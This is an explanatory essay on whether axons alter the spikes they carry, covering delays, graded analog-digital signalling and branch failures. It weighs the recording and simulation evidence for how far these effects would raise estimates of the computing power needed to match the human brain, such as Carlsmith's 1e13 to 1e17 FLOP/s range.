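# Axonal computation and estimates of the brain's computing power

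## What axons do and how the brain's computing power is estimated

An axon is the fibre that carries a neuron's output from its cell body to other cells. The output consists of spikes, or action potentials, which are brief electrical pulses that travel along the fibre to the synapses, the junctions where one cell acts on another. Physiologists who record from axons find that recent activity can alter a spike's shape, its speed and sometimes whether it arrives. Many models of the brain ignore these effects and treat the axon as a wire.

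What axons do matters to forecasters of artificial intelligence, who want to know how much computing power would match a human brain. They usually estimate this by counting the spikes that reach synapses and assigning a few arithmetic operations to each. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, made an estimate of this sort for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, after consulting more than 30 experts. If axons alter the signals they carry, estimates that treat them as wires may be too low.

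### One spike, from cell body to synapse

The inside of a resting neuron is at about −70 millivolts relative to the outside. Signals from other cells, which arrive mostly on branched extensions called dendrites, push that voltage up or down. If it reaches a threshold, typically near −55 millivolts, sodium channels in the membrane open and positive ions rush in, causing a sharp rise in voltage called a spike. In mammals the spike usually starts in a specialised stretch of the axon called the axon initial segment. The review *Axonal Computations* (Alcami and El Hady, 2019) puts the usual starting point 20 to 40 micrometres from the cell body.

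From there each excited patch of membrane brings the next patch to threshold, which renews the spike and lets it travel a long distance without fading. Its speed depends heavily on the fibre. Alcami and El Hady give a range from tens of centimetres per second in thin bare axons to 100 metres per second in giant axons wrapped in myelin, a fatty insulating sheath. A spike takes 20 milliseconds to cover one centimetre at half a metre per second, and a tenth of a millisecond at 100 metres per second.

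Most axons also branch repeatedly. Some stay within a small patch of tissue, while one honeybee neuron that Alcami and El Hady show reaches many regions on both sides of the brain. A human neuron makes 1,000 to 10,000 synapses on average, according to the figures Carlsmith uses, so a single spike at the initial segment reaches thousands of synapses.

Spikes arrive at presynaptic terminals, which are swellings on the axon. There, a spike opens calcium channels, calcium flows in, and small sacs of chemical transmitter merge with the membrane and empty into the gap between the cells. The transmitter binds to receptors on the receiving cell and slightly raises or lowers its voltage. A spike does not always release transmitter, and the probability that it does so at a single release site can be below 10% or above 90%. The textbook account therefore includes some unreliability, but only at the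 terminal, not in the axon leading to it.

This can be called the relay view. In this view, only the timing of a spike matters, and every synapse on the axon gets the same list of firing times, shifted by a fixed delay that depends on the branch. A modeller who accepts this can leave out the axon and use only each neuron's firing times and a table of delays.

Alcami and El Hady complain that this habit leaves axons "reduced to simple, static, and reliable devices". These adjectives match the three ways the relay view can fail. An axon is not simple if its voltage or the shape of the spike changes how much transmitter the terminal releases. It is not static if the travel time depends on how recently the axon last fired, because a fixed table of delays would then be wrong. It is not reliable if a spike fails partway along it, for instance at a fork, so that some synapses receive no signal.

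Even if axons compute constantly, they could add very little to an estimate of the brain's computing power. Alcami and El Hady count any modification of a neuron's input-output relation as a computation. That definition is sensible for physiology, but it doesn't measure how many operations a computer would need to reproduce the modification. For example, a delay that grows by a known amount after each recent spike counts as a computation, but a computer can reproduce it with a few multiplications and additions.

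### What the estimate measures

The unit of computing power is FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) per second. A floating-point operation is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that a computer stores in a form like scientific notation. The notation 1e15 means a 1 followed by fifteen zeros. A V100, a graphics processor that cost about $10,000 in 2020, performs up to about 1e14 FLOP/s.

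Carlsmith assumes that a computer could do the brain's tasks with enough FLOPs, the right software and ample memory, not that the brain itself performs FLOPs. He uses four methods to estimate how much computing power this would take. He most trusts the mechanistic method, which estimates the FLOP/s needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to match its performance on tasks. A second method scales up from artificial systems that do the job of a single brain region, a third starts from the brain's energy use and the physics of erasing information, and a fourth is based on how much data the brain moves around.

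Carlsmith looks for an amount of computing power large enough for any cognitive task a human brain can perform, not the amount a faithful simulation of the tissue would need. He compares the problem to planning a bridge with only one old bridge to study. Counting the old bridge's bricks gives a number that is enough, but not necessarily the fewest that could work. If the old bridge is made of steel, there is no obvious fact about how many bricks it is "equivalent" to. The computing power needed for the brain's tasks and for a faithful simulation can differ enormously. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that brain emulation would take 1e15 FLOP/s for a coarse model of neuron populations and 1e43 FLOP/s for a model of the random behaviour of single molecules.

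Modelling parts one by one can also greatly overestimate computing power. Carlsmith applies the method to the V100 chip as if nobody knew how it worked. At one FLOP per switch, 2e10 transistors each switching about 1e9 times a second give 2e19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times the chip's real capacity.

Carlsmith decides which details to include by reasoning that a process inside a cell can affect task performance only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model that gets those signals right can therefore leave out the rest of the cell's chemistry. This reasoning rules out many details, but it gives no reason to leave out axons, which lie between the place where a spike starts and the synapses where the signal leaves the cell. Most of the evidence that simple neuron models work comes from tests of how well they predict when a neuron spikes. A model could predict every spike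 correctly and still send the wrong signal to half the neuron's synapses.

So an axonal effect raises the estimate only if it affects what the brain can do and no formula that takes little computation can capture it.

### The budget

Carlsmith splits the total into standard neuron signalling, learning and everything else. Standard signalling consists of what happens at synapses and what determines whether a neuron fires. For synapses, he counts "spikes through synapses", one for each spike that arrives at a synapse.

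| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses in the brain | 1e14 | 1e15 |
| Spikes per second at each synapse | 0.1 | 1 |
| Spikes through synapses per second | 1e13 | 1e15 |
| FLOPs for each | 1 | 100 |
| FLOP/s for synaptic transmission | 1e13 | 1e17 |

Carlsmith's firing rates are low compared with older estimates, many of which assumed 10 or even 100 spikes per second. Carlsmith justifies the lower rates by how much energy spikes use. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that the brain's energy supply allows neurons in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, an average of about 0.16 spikes per second. At 1.8 per second, spiking would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Recordings tend to show higher rates, but electrodes often pick up the most active cells. If the true average were 10 per second, the high end of the estimate would rise tenfold.

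The figure of one FLOP per spike assumes the simplest model of a synapse, in which each spike adds a number, the synapse's strength or "weight", to the receiving cell's voltage. The high figure of 100 has a looser basis. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOPs for the way the receiving cell's channels open and close over about 20 milliseconds after a spike, and Carlsmith rounds this up to 100 to allow for anything else he may have missed.

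Deciding when neurons fire takes computation beyond what synapses require. The brain has only about 1e11 neurons, a thousand or more times fewer than its synapses, but this computation is still significant because a model usually has to update a neuron's voltage many times a second, whether or not the neuron fires. Eugene Izhikevich's simplified spiking model, which uses two equations to reproduce many of the firing patterns seen in real cells, takes 13 FLOPs per millisecond, or 13,000 FLOP/s per neuron and about 1e15 FLOP/s for the brain. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which follows the flow of different ions through the membrane, takes about 120 FLOPs for every tenth of a millisecond, or roughly 1e17 FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith uses the Hodgkin-Huxley figure as his high end because he thinks it is more than the brain's task requires.

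Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley built their model to explain the spike in a squid's giant axon. But Carlsmith's estimate uses a single-compartment version, which has one voltage for the entire cell and therefore no length for a spike to travel along. Even the high end of his estimate for firing decisions thus adds detail only about when a neuron fires, not about what happens to the spike afterwards.

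The right model of a neuron could require far more computation. The main evidence for this comes from David Beniaguev and colleagues, who in 2020 trained an artificial neural network to imitate a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron. The network needed seven layers, and Carlsmith estimates that running it for every neuron in the brain would take around 1e21 FLOP/s. He gives the result limited weight, partly because a smaller network might do as well. The complexity in that case came from the dendrites, on the input side of the cell.

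The range for learning is similar to the others, up to 1e17, because several proposed learning rules require only a few operations per synaptic event. The estimate adds nothing for the remaining mechanisms, which include unusual axon signalling. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), a shorter summary, Carlsmith explains that he is asking whether these mechanisms would noticeably increase an estimate that already covers the rest, not whether they matter. His best guess is that they would not increase it noticeably.

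The overall range is therefore 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. Adding three components of that size would triple these figures, but Carlsmith regards adjusting for a factor of three as false precision here, and he is surely right. He thinks 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform the brain's tasks, and he puts the chance that they require more than 1e21 FLOP/s at under 10%.

He also gives odds for a narrower case, a model with a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse, each playing roughly the role of its biological counterpart. His median for this case is again about 1e15, with a 20% chance that the model needs between 1e17 and 1e21 and a 5% chance that it needs more. He calls these rough subjective probabilities about unsettled science. They are a careful non-specialist's summary of what the experts told him, and they depend on an assumption about counting.

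### Per spike or per time step

The estimate assumes that a synapse adds FLOPs only when a spike arrives. Carlsmith calls this "sparse FLOPs". The alternative is to divide time into short steps and count FLOPs for every synapse at every step, whether or not a spike arrives.

A synapse that receives one spike per second requires one FLOP/s if each spike takes one FLOP, but 1,000 FLOP/s if the synapse is updated every millisecond at one FLOP per step. If it receives a spike only every ten seconds, the ratio is 10,000 to one. For the whole brain, updating 1e14 to 1e15 synapses 1,000 times per second requires 1e17 to 1e18 FLOP/s, even without any added biological detail. Steps of a tenth of a millisecond would raise this to 1e18 to 1e19 FLOP/s. Carlsmith concedes that the choice to count spikes "is doing a lot of work", and several of the experts he consulted count time steps by default.

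He defends this by arguing that if a synapse's weight doesn't change between spikes, there is nothing to calculate until the next spike arrives. Real simulations have worked this way, including a 2009 model of the cortex by a group at IBM, which updated neurons at every time step but synapses only when a spike arrived.

The defence also covers some quantities that change between spikes. If a quantity fades at a known rate, the computer can record the time of the last spike and calculate the current value in one step when the next spike arrives, with no computation in between. The shortcut fails if the quantity keeps responding to new influences between spikes in a way that no formula can reconstruct afterwards.

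Axonal effects could fall on either side of that line. If a delay or a failure depends only on the times of earlier spikes, the model can compute it when the next spike arrives, which adds a few operations per arrival. A voltage that drifts continuously is harder to handle, though the amount of computation depends on how many separate copies of it the model must track. At one FLOP per millisecond for each copy, one copy per neuron takes 1e14 FLOP/s, a tenth of Carlsmith's central figure, while one copy per synapse takes at least 1e17 FLOP/s.

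## What recordings from axons show

Recording from axons in the cortex is hard because most of them are so thin. Physiologists usually measure a neuron's voltage by sealing a glass pipette against its membrane, a technique called patch-clamp. This is easy on a cell body, which is 8 to 30 micrometres across, but a thin axon is only about 0.2 micrometres across. Emmenegger, Obien and colleagues (2019), in *Technologies to Study Action Potential Propagation With a Focus on HD-MEAs*, compare three ways around this problem. Pipettes can be sealed onto the swellings, called blebs, that form where slicing has cut an axon, but they can record from only two points on a fibre at a time. Chips with thousands of tiny electrodes can track a spike along its whole route, but they can't detect the small changes in voltage between spikes. Proteins whose glow changes with voltage also show a spike's route,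 though one group that used them had to average the signal over 200 to 17,000 repeats.

### Graded voltages and transmitter release

In 2006 two groups showed that changes in a neuron's voltage between spikes alter how much transmitter the next spike releases, an effect called analog-digital signalling. In the relay view, these changes matter only if they set off a spike.

In *Modulation of intracortical synaptic potentials by presynaptic somatic membrane potential*, Shu, Hasenstaub and colleagues (2006) made patch-clamp recordings from 28 pairs of connected neurons in slices of ferret prefrontal cortex. They made one cell of each pair fire and measured the response in the other. In 18 pairs, the response grew by a median of 29% when they raised the sending cell's voltage from about −62 to −48 millivolts, just below the threshold for firing, before making it fire.

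Alle and Geiger (2006), in *Combined Analog and Action Potential Coding in Hippocampal Mossy Fibers*, recorded directly from axon terminals in slices of rat hippocampus at about 34 °C. They chose axons called mossy fibres because their terminals are large enough to record from with a pipette. When they stimulated the inputs to the cell bodies, a smooth rise in voltage reached terminals roughly 700 micrometres down the axon. It averaged 4.3 millivolts and lasted about a tenth of a second. They then imitated this rise in a terminal and triggered a spike 10 to 20 milliseconds after its peak. The receiving cell's response was 43% larger than its response to a spike alone.

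The effect also occurs in people. Mittermaier, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2024), in *Membrane potential states gate synaptic consolidation in human neocortical tissue*, cut slices from cortex that surgeons had removed from 45 patients with epilepsy or brain tumours, and recorded from them at about 35 °C. Their account of the mechanism has five steps:

1. The cell body's voltage rises, by about 20 millivolts in these experiments, and the rise spreads passively down the axon, shrinking as it goes.
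2. In the axon, the higher voltage inactivates potassium channels of a type called Kv1. Inactivated channels stay shut until the voltage has been back near rest for a while.
3. Kv1 channels help to end a spike, so with fewer of them available the next spike lasts longer. After one second of raised voltage, spikes in the axon were 13% wider at half their height.
4. A longer spike keeps calcium channels at the terminal open for longer, and more calcium enters.
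5. The extra calcium makes the terminal more likely to release transmitter.

Mittermaier and colleagues measured the first three steps and the stronger response at the end, but relied on earlier animal studies for the fourth. The second step is slow. The potassium channels inactivated in two phases, with time constants of 120 milliseconds and 1.3 seconds, so raising the voltage for 50 milliseconds had no effect on the average response, while 200 milliseconds increased it by 11% and a full second by 19%. The effect was reliable only when the voltage at the cell body rose by more than 10 millivolts, and it was gone five seconds later. It was largest at unreliable synapses. Synapses that already released transmitter nearly every time could not become more reliable until a drug made release less likely.

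This explanation doesn't fit the mossy fibres. Alle and Geiger detected no change in the spike's shape there, or in the calcium current when they imposed the same voltages on the terminal. A calcium-binding chemical appeared to reduce the 43% gain to 21%, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. They suggest that background calcium contributes, and that voltage may also act directly on the release machinery. A model that includes analog-digital signalling might therefore need different rules for different cell types.

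*Fluorescence lifetime imaging reveals regulation of presynaptic Ca2+ by glutamate uptake* (Tyurikova, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) reports a null result for the fourth step. The team used a calcium-sensitive dye to measure calcium entry in single terminals in slices of mouse visual cortex. Shifting the cell body's voltage by 15 millivolts in either direction for half a second had no consistent effect. They kept cells whose calcium readings varied by up to about 20% between trials, so they could have missed a small change. Their result doesn't invalidate the direct measurements of stronger transmission, but it leaves the calcium step less certain than the others.

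A fall in voltage works much faster. *Presynaptic hyperpolarization induces a fast analogue modulation of spike-evoked transmission* (Rama, Zbili and colleagues, 2015) reports recordings from connected pairs of cells in cultured slices of rat hippocampus. Lowering the sending cell's voltage for only 15 milliseconds before a spike increased the receiving cell's response by 11%, and lowering it for 50 milliseconds increased the response by 16%. A drop of about 10 millivolts was enough for the full effect. In fresh slices of rat cortex, a drop lasting 200 milliseconds increased the response by about 10%.

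Sodium channels explain the speed. According to the review *Dynamic Control of Neurotransmitter Release by Presynaptic Potential*, 70 to 80% of the sodium channels in some axons may be inactivated at rest, compared with about 20% at the cell body. A brief drop in voltage makes some of them available again, so the next spike is taller and lets in more calcium. An inhibitory input, which makes a neuron less likely to fire, can therefore strengthen the effect of the spike that follows.

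The slow and fast effects can also add up. Mittermaier and colleagues raised the voltage for 800 milliseconds and then let it return to rest for 200, a sequence that resembles the slow waves of deep sleep. The sodium channels recovered in that time but most of the potassium channels did not, so the spikes were both tall and wide, and responses rose by 27%. When the group drove two or three cells that converged on one target, the same sequence increased the share of trials in which the target fired from 27% to 51%. A modest change at each synapse can nearly double a cell's output, at least when the cell is held close to threshold, as it was in this experiment.

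### How far the voltage reaches

Unlike a spike, a graded voltage fades with distance, according to

V(x) = V(0) × e^(−x/λ),

where V(0) is the change in voltage at the start, x is the distance along the axon, and λ is the length constant, the distance over which the change falls to about 37% of its starting value. In the mossy fibres, for example, Alle and Geiger estimated a rise of 22 millivolts at the cell body and a length constant of 430 micrometres. At 700 micrometres the formula gives 4.3 millivolts, which is what they recorded on average.

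| Axons | Length constant | Left at 0.2 mm | Left at 0.5 mm | Left at 1 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cortex (Mittermaier and colleagues) | 550 µm | 70% | 40% | 16% |
| Rat mossy fibres (Alle and Geiger) | 430 µm | 63% | 31% | 10% |
| Rat hippocampus, area CA3 (Rama and colleagues) | 212 µm | 39% | 9% | 1% |

The last row describes how the increase in spike height fades, not how the voltage itself does. In the human axons, a 20-millivolt rise at the cell body would shrink to about 8 millivolts after half a millimetre and 3 after a millimetre. Nothing measurable would remain after a centimetre, so the effect is confined to a neuron's nearby synapses and doesn't reach connections between distant brain regions. Within that range, it occurs at synapses onto more than one kind of cell. *Action Potential Modulation in CA1 Pyramidal Neuron Axons Facilitates OLM Interneuron Activation* reports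 it in rat hippocampus at synapses onto inhibitory cells, about 300 micrometres along the axon.

Where the voltage starts matters as much as how far it spreads. If it starts in the cell body, a model that calculates when the neuron fires already includes it, and needs only a distance for each nearby synapse. A voltage that starts in the axon is harder to model. Trigo's 2019 review, *Antidromic Analog Signaling*, describes cultured Purkinje cells, large neurons of the cerebellum, whose terminals respond to the transmitter GABA. Current injected into one terminal spread to its neighbours with a length constant of only about 100 micrometres. A model of the cell body would omit such local signals, and including them might mean tracking many on each axon. Trigo suspects they are more common than signals that spread from the cell body, but acknowledges that few experiments have documented them.

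### Slowing and failure in busy axons

The effect of recent activity on conduction also depends largely on sodium channels. Each spike leaves some of them inactivated. If another spike follows too soon, each patch of membrane has fewer available channels to excite the next patch, so the spike slows down, or stops if there are too few.

Yang, Gu and colleagues (2014), in *Essential role of axonal VGSC inactivation in time-dependent deceleration and unreliability*, observed spikes slowing and failing in slices of cerebellum. With one pipette on a Purkinje cell's body and another on the cut end of its axon, they made the cell fire 100 or 200 times a second for half a second. Spikes travelled more and more slowly, and later some failed to arrive. The effect was stronger at the higher rate. After a failure the next spike was faster, as expected if the pause had let sodium channels recover. A sea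 anemone toxin that prevents these channels from inactivating reduced both the slowing and the failures. The group counted a spike as missing if its signal didn't rise clearly above the noise, so a spike that had only shrunk could have counted as a failure.

Spike history can matter at lower rates and over much longer periods. Zhang, Bucher and Nadim (2017), in *Ionic mechanisms underlying history-dependence of conduction delay in an unmyelinated axon*, studied a motor neuron that drives part of a lobster's stomach and has a bare axon several centimetres long. They compared a model of the axon with recordings from the real one during five minutes of stimulation at random intervals, averaging ten times a second. The conduction delay was shortest when spikes were about 25 milliseconds apart, and longer when they were closer together or further apart. Over several minutes, the average delay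 and its variability both increased.

In the model, the slow change came from a pump that removes the sodium entering during spikes. The pump gradually makes the inside of the axon more negative, which alters how the sodium channels behave. The transmitter dopamine strengthens a second current that opposes this drift. In the real axon, dopamine greatly reduced the effect of spike history. A drug had blocked the second current in the axons used for the five-minute recordings, so those recordings show the effect near its maximum.

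Zhang and colleagues could predict the delays with a fairly simple equation, in both the model and the recordings, which helps anyone estimating computing power. But when they stimulated an axon that followed the standard Hodgkin-Huxley equations, it showed no slow change. Even a detailed model of the spike can therefore miss a delay that builds up over minutes.

Electrode chips provide the best view of conduction in mammalian axons. Radivojevic, Rostedt Punga and Radisic (2023), in *Functional imaging of conduction dynamics in cortical and spinal axons*, grew neurons from rat embryos on a chip with 26,400 electrodes spaced 17.5 micrometres apart. They traced 1.86 metres of axon in all, including single branching axons up to 5 centimetres long. Because the signals were so faint, they averaged 200 recordings at each electrode, which suits mapping a spike's route but hides differences between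 individual spikes. They cite an earlier experiment in which conduction speed fell by more than 20% at high firing rates.

If a spike that normally moves at half a metre per second slowed by 20%, it would arrive half a millisecond late after a millimetre and 5 milliseconds late after a centimetre. Whether that matters depends on how precisely the receiving cells use timing and how often axons fire at such high rates. Purkinje cells can fire up to 500 times a second, so testing them at 200 is reasonable. If the average cortical neuron fires about once a second or less, as Carlsmith assumes, its axon has plenty of time to recover between most spikes, except in bursts.

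### Branch points and spikes that start in the distal axon

Spikes can fail where an axon forks, because the current from one fibre has to charge the membrane of two. If the branches are thick, the voltage may not reach threshold. Alcami and El Hady note that physiologists have seen failures in many types of neuron, mostly at high firing rates. Repeated spikes let potassium build up outside the fibre, which keeps the voltage raised and inactivates sodium channels. They think failures probably affect only a fraction of spikes at ordinary firing rates.

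Evidence from the cortex suggests that few spikes fail at axon branch points. Charles Cox and colleagues reported in 2000 that spikes reliably spread into the branches of cortical axons in rat slices. In mouse slices, Tyurikova and colleagues found that spikes let more calcium into terminals on later branches than on earlier ones, the opposite of what would happen if spikes weakened at every fork. However, they sampled only terminals that clearly responded to a spike, so their work can't provide a failure rate. Branch-point failure does occur, but the view that axons simply relay spikes looks close to right for cortical neurons firing at normal rates.

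Spikes that start far down the axon are a more awkward exception, because the cell body may never register them. The clearest example that serves a function comes from a motor neuron in the crab's stomach system, described by Alcami and El Hady. When the muscle contracts, it triggers spikes at the far end of the axon. These spikes excite the muscle but not the terminals near the cell body, which connect to other neurons, so the muscle and those neurons receive different signals from the same cell.

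Mammalian axons can do something similar in the laboratory. In hippocampal slices with a fast rhythm called gamma, axons of one cell type fired five times as often as their cell bodies did. An inhibitory neuron that contacts the start of the axon kept the extra spikes from travelling back to the cell body, so an electrode there would have missed four spikes out of five. Trigo describes another case in which experimenters repeatedly injected current into inhibitory neurons of the hippocampus. The distal axons eventually began to fire on their own and continued for tens of seconds after the current stopped.

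### From slices to living animals

Almost all of this evidence comes from slices and cultures. Several groups have measured the effects in different species with different methods, which is enough to establish that they exist. These experiments are much weaker evidence of how large the effects are in a working brain.

Ion channels open and close more slowly in the cold, but this is a minor concern for the mossy-fibre and human recordings, which the experimenters made close to body temperature. The fluid around the slice can matter more. Rama and colleagues at first used more than twice the normal concentration of calcium, to make synapses easier to study, and this hid most of the effect of a brief drop in voltage. The drop strengthened transmission in mature cells by only 4%, compared with 16% at a normal calcium concentration.

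In a living brain, calcium could also have the opposite effect. During deep sleep, cortical neurons alternate between active phases of raised voltage and silent phases, and calcium outside the cells falls during the active ones. Mittermaier and colleagues think this fall probably outweighs the widening of spikes, since recordings from living animals show synapses becoming less reliable when an active phase is long. They expect the gain to remain only around the transition from a silent phase to an active one. If they are right, raised voltage has a much smaller effect for most of the night than it does in a slice given half a second of steady current.

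The stimuli are often artificial as well. Few neurons hold a steady voltage just below threshold for ten seconds, as some cells in Rama's experiments had to, or fire at a regular 200 spikes a second. Slicing also damages axons, and Alcami and El Hady warn that the internal skeleton of an injured axon may reorganise and change how its sodium channels behave. This casts some doubt on every recording from a bleb, including the human ones.

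There is little evidence from behaving animals. A 2010 study of the hippocampus, described by Trigo, comes closest to a link with behaviour. About a third of the spiking activity in the recorded cells consisted of small events called spikelets, and their frequency varied with the animal's location. Trigo thinks the spikelets were probably spikes that had started in the axon, but their link with location is only a correlation. To show that an animal relies on an axonal effect, an experimenter would have to remove the effect without changing the rest of the neuron's activity and find that the animal did worse at some task, which none of the work described here did.

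It may be possible to measure these effects in a moving animal. *Axonal activity in vivo* (Barry, 2015) reviews recordings from freely moving rats that contain unusually brief spikes, lasting less than about 0.17 milliseconds from peak to trough. These spikes persisted for at least the first few minutes after a drug silenced nearby cell bodies, which suggests they came from axons. An axonal recording alone can't show whether a spike was late, because that requires knowing when it left the cell body. One group recorded both ends of the same neuron in the thalamus and found that spikes reached the axon's far branches within half a millisecond.

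## What simulations and timing circuits show

Recordings show that axons can delay, strengthen or lose spikes, but not whether these effects help an animal perform any task. Of the tasks they might help with, modellers have explored timing most. Axons differ in length and thickness, so spikes take different times to travel along them, and spikes that leave different cells at different moments can reach a target together. A cell that fires only when its inputs coincide can then detect which input fired first, and by how much.

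### Fixed and history-dependent delays

Suppose spikes from input A take 7 milliseconds to reach a cell, spikes from input B take 2, and the cell fires only when both arrive together. All times in the table are in milliseconds.

| A's delay | A fires at | B fires at | A arrives at | B arrives at | Does the cell fire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 5 | 7 | 7 | Yes |
| 7 | 5 | 0 | 12 | 2 | No |
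| 8 | 0 | 5 | 8 | 7 | Only if it tolerates a gap of 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 6 | 8 | 8 | Yes |

With the original delays, the cell detects A firing 5 milliseconds before B. A spike that leaves at time t arrives at t + d, where d is constant, so a modeller needs to store only one number per connection.

In the last two rows, a burst of activity has slowed A's axon by a millisecond, and the cell now detects an interval of 6 milliseconds. The delay is now a function of the axon's past spikes, so the model must recalculate it for each spike. The function may be fairly simple, as it was for the lobster axon that Zhang and colleagues modelled.

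Whether a millisecond matters depends on how close together signals must arrive for the cell to respond. If they can arrive up to 3 milliseconds apart, the cell responds to intervals of 2 to 8 milliseconds before the slowing and 3 to 9 afterwards, so an interval of 5 triggers it either way. If they must arrive within 0.4 milliseconds of each other, the two ranges don't overlap, and the cell no longer detects the original pattern after the slowing. Even then, the change may be an error. It helps only if the circuit works better when the cell responds to longer intervals after A has been firing frequently.

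### The owl's sound-localization circuit

The clearest known use of axonal delays is in locating sounds. A sound from one side reaches the nearer ear first, and the lag between the ears indicates its direction. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed that axonal delays could offset this lag, so that signals from the two ears reach a cell at the same time and make it fire. Each cell would have a pair of delays suited to a particular lag, so which cell fired would indicate the direction. Catherine Carr and Masakazu Konishi described a circuit of this kind in the barn owl's brainstem in 1990.

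In birds, according to Alcami and El Hady, the axons that cross from the opposite side of the head are longer, but they are also thicker and have longer stretches of myelin between the gaps where the spike renews itself. Both features speed up conduction, so signals from the two sides arrive together despite the difference in distance.

So at least one circuit depends on axonal delays for a task that an animal actually performs, but those delays have to stay the same. If an animal's ears are 5 centimetres apart, a sound reaches one ear at most about 0.15 milliseconds before the other. If an axon on one side delayed its spikes by an extra 0.1 milliseconds after a burst, the animal would badly misjudge where the sound came from. Alcami and El Hady note that some auditory axons carry up to 1,000 spikes a second without failures, which is the sort of reliability such a circuit would require.

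The owl's circuit doesn't show whether cortical neurons use the exact timing of spikes. It has one narrow job, and the physics of sound determines which intervals it must detect, whereas a cortical neuron receives spikes from thousands of cells for many purposes. To find out for the cortex, an experimenter would have to measure the spread of delays in one bundle of axons and test whether the cells it reaches respond to firing order. Bi and Sun (2026), in *From anatomy to computation*, say they know of no public dataset with both measurements.

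### Delays in models of the cortex

Izhikevich, whose simplified neuron appears in Carlsmith's estimate, also built the best-known model of what delays might do in the cortex. *Polychronization* (Izhikevich, 2006) simulated 1,000 of these simplified neurons, 800 excitatory and 200 inhibitory, with a 10% chance of a connection between any two. Each connection had a fixed random delay of 1 to 20 milliseconds. A learning rule strengthened an excitatory connection when its spike arrived shortly before the receiving cell fired, and weakened it when the spike arrived after the cell had fired.

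From this random start, the network developed groups of neurons that fired in a set order with millisecond precision. The first few spikes in a group left at different times but reached the next cell together, which made it fire and help set off another. Izhikevich called these groups polychronous, meaning "many-timed". He counted 5,269 of them, more than five times the number of neurons. Groups had 25 neurons on average, and each neuron belonged to about 131 groups. He also stimulated 40 neurons repeatedly for 20 minutes, in either one order or the reverse, and 15 new groups formed for the first pattern and 10 for the second. Delays could therefore let a small network store many more patterns than it has cells.

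However, the groups accounted for less than 4% of the network's spikes, and each presentation of a learned pattern activated only two or three of that pattern's groups, apparently at random. Izhikevich also let connections grow until two incoming spikes were enough to fire a cell, which makes long chains easier to sustain than with the weak synapses typical of the cortex. He gave the network no task, so the number of groups measures potential memory rather than improved behaviour.

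Izhikevich also makes a biological argument. Conduction delays in the mammalian cortex range from 0.1 to 44 milliseconds, but the delay between any given pair of neurons repeats to within a fraction of a millisecond. He asks why the brain would maintain such precise delays if spike timing didn't matter. The brain may not have to do anything to maintain them, because an axon of a given length and thickness conducts at much the same speed each time. His argument also counts against history-dependent delays, since his groups can recur only if the delays stay the same.

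Izhikevich's learning rule suggests one way past activity could matter. The review *Time delays in computational models of neuronal and synaptic dynamics* explains that learning depends on when a spike reaches the synapse, not on when it left the cell body. If a spike that normally arrives half a millisecond before the receiving cell fires comes a millisecond late, the connection weakens instead of strengthening. Delays in Izhikevich's model are fixed, so it can't be used to test whether such shifts would help or harm.

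Bi and Sun modeled what a neuron detects when its delays are random. They simulated populations of 1,000 neurons, each with random connections from 200 input cells. Two groups of 40 inputs fired in short volleys, 15 milliseconds apart. Some neurons, which they call event detectors, responded to a single volley, while others, called sequence detectors, fired only when both came.

When the delays were nearly equal, about one neuron in ten was an event detector and none was a sequence detector. Sequence detectors outnumbered event detectors once the delays ranged from zero to 16.7 milliseconds, a range slightly longer than the gap between the volleys. Almost all of the sequence detectors did not respond to the same volleys in reverse order. Myelin makes axons conduct roughly ten times faster and so narrows the spread of delays. If Bi and Sun are right, myelin therefore helps determine which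 kind of pattern a neuron detects.

They also tested what happens when delays change. They found the sequence detectors in populations with delays of up to 20 milliseconds, then altered each delay by a random percentage.

| Change to the delays | Sequence detectors that still worked |
|---|---|
| Random, standard deviation 2% | 74% |
| Random, standard deviation 5% | 57% |
| Random, standard deviation 10% | 44% |
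| All 5% longer | 69% |
| All 20% longer | 44% |

The change in the last row is similar in size to the slowing measured in axons at high firing rates. In this model, changes in conduction impair the detectors. The detectors could tolerate a timing error of roughly 0.5 to 1.4 milliseconds, depending on how many inputs had to coincide, and a wider range of delays did not raise that limit.

That conclusion depends on debatable choices. A network might learn to exploit a regular dependence on past spikes, unlike random errors. Bi and Sun also assume that inputs must arrive within about a millisecond of each other, which is at the narrow end of the range physiologists have measured. In slices of mouse cortex, repeated stimulation widens this window from about 1 millisecond towards 10, enough to hide most changes in delay. Nobody has yet tested the model against recordings of neurons.

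### Simulations of branching and myelin

More detailed simulations follow a spike through the branches of a single axon. Sengupta, Luebke and Weaver (2025), in *Axon collateralization and focal myelin dystrophy alter action potential propagation*, modelled neurons from the prefrontal cortex of rhesus monkeys. Each model neuron had a main axon with 30 myelinated segments, and most versions had one or two side branches. Halving the thickness of one side branch slowed spikes in that branch but not in the main axon or the other branch. A neuron can therefore have a separate delay for each target, which the relay view already allows.

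Damage had larger effects, especially at branch points. When the team removed all the myelin from a fifth of the main axon's segments, around a branch point, spikes in one representative model arrived more than 6 milliseconds late. Replacing the lost myelin with shorter, thinner segments cut the extra delay to less than half a millisecond. A 6-millisecond delay would ruin detection of the intervals discussed above, but it depends on the axon's structure, not its recent spikes. Activity can remodel myelin in healthy animals too, though Bi and Sun note that changes large enough to affect conduction probably take days to weeks. A model of a task that lasts seconds or minutes can therefore still store such a delay as a single fixed number.

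Myelin could also help analog-digital signalling reach synapses farther away than those where physiologists have recorded it. Zbili and Debanne (2020), in *Myelination Increases the Spatial Extent of Analog-Digital Modulation of Synaptic Transmission*, point out that earlier experiments used unmyelinated axons or young animals whose myelin was incomplete. They simulated a large cell from rat cortex with 1,982 presynaptic sites and raised the voltage of its cell body by 15 millivolts for ten seconds. At the nearest site, the next spike let in 13% more calcium, and the receiving cell's response grew by 37%. The response grew more than the calcium entry because the model assumes that the response is proportional to calcium entry raised to the power of 2.5 (1.134^2.5 ≈ 1.37).

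| | Bare main axon | Main axon with 15 layers of myelin |
|---|---|---|
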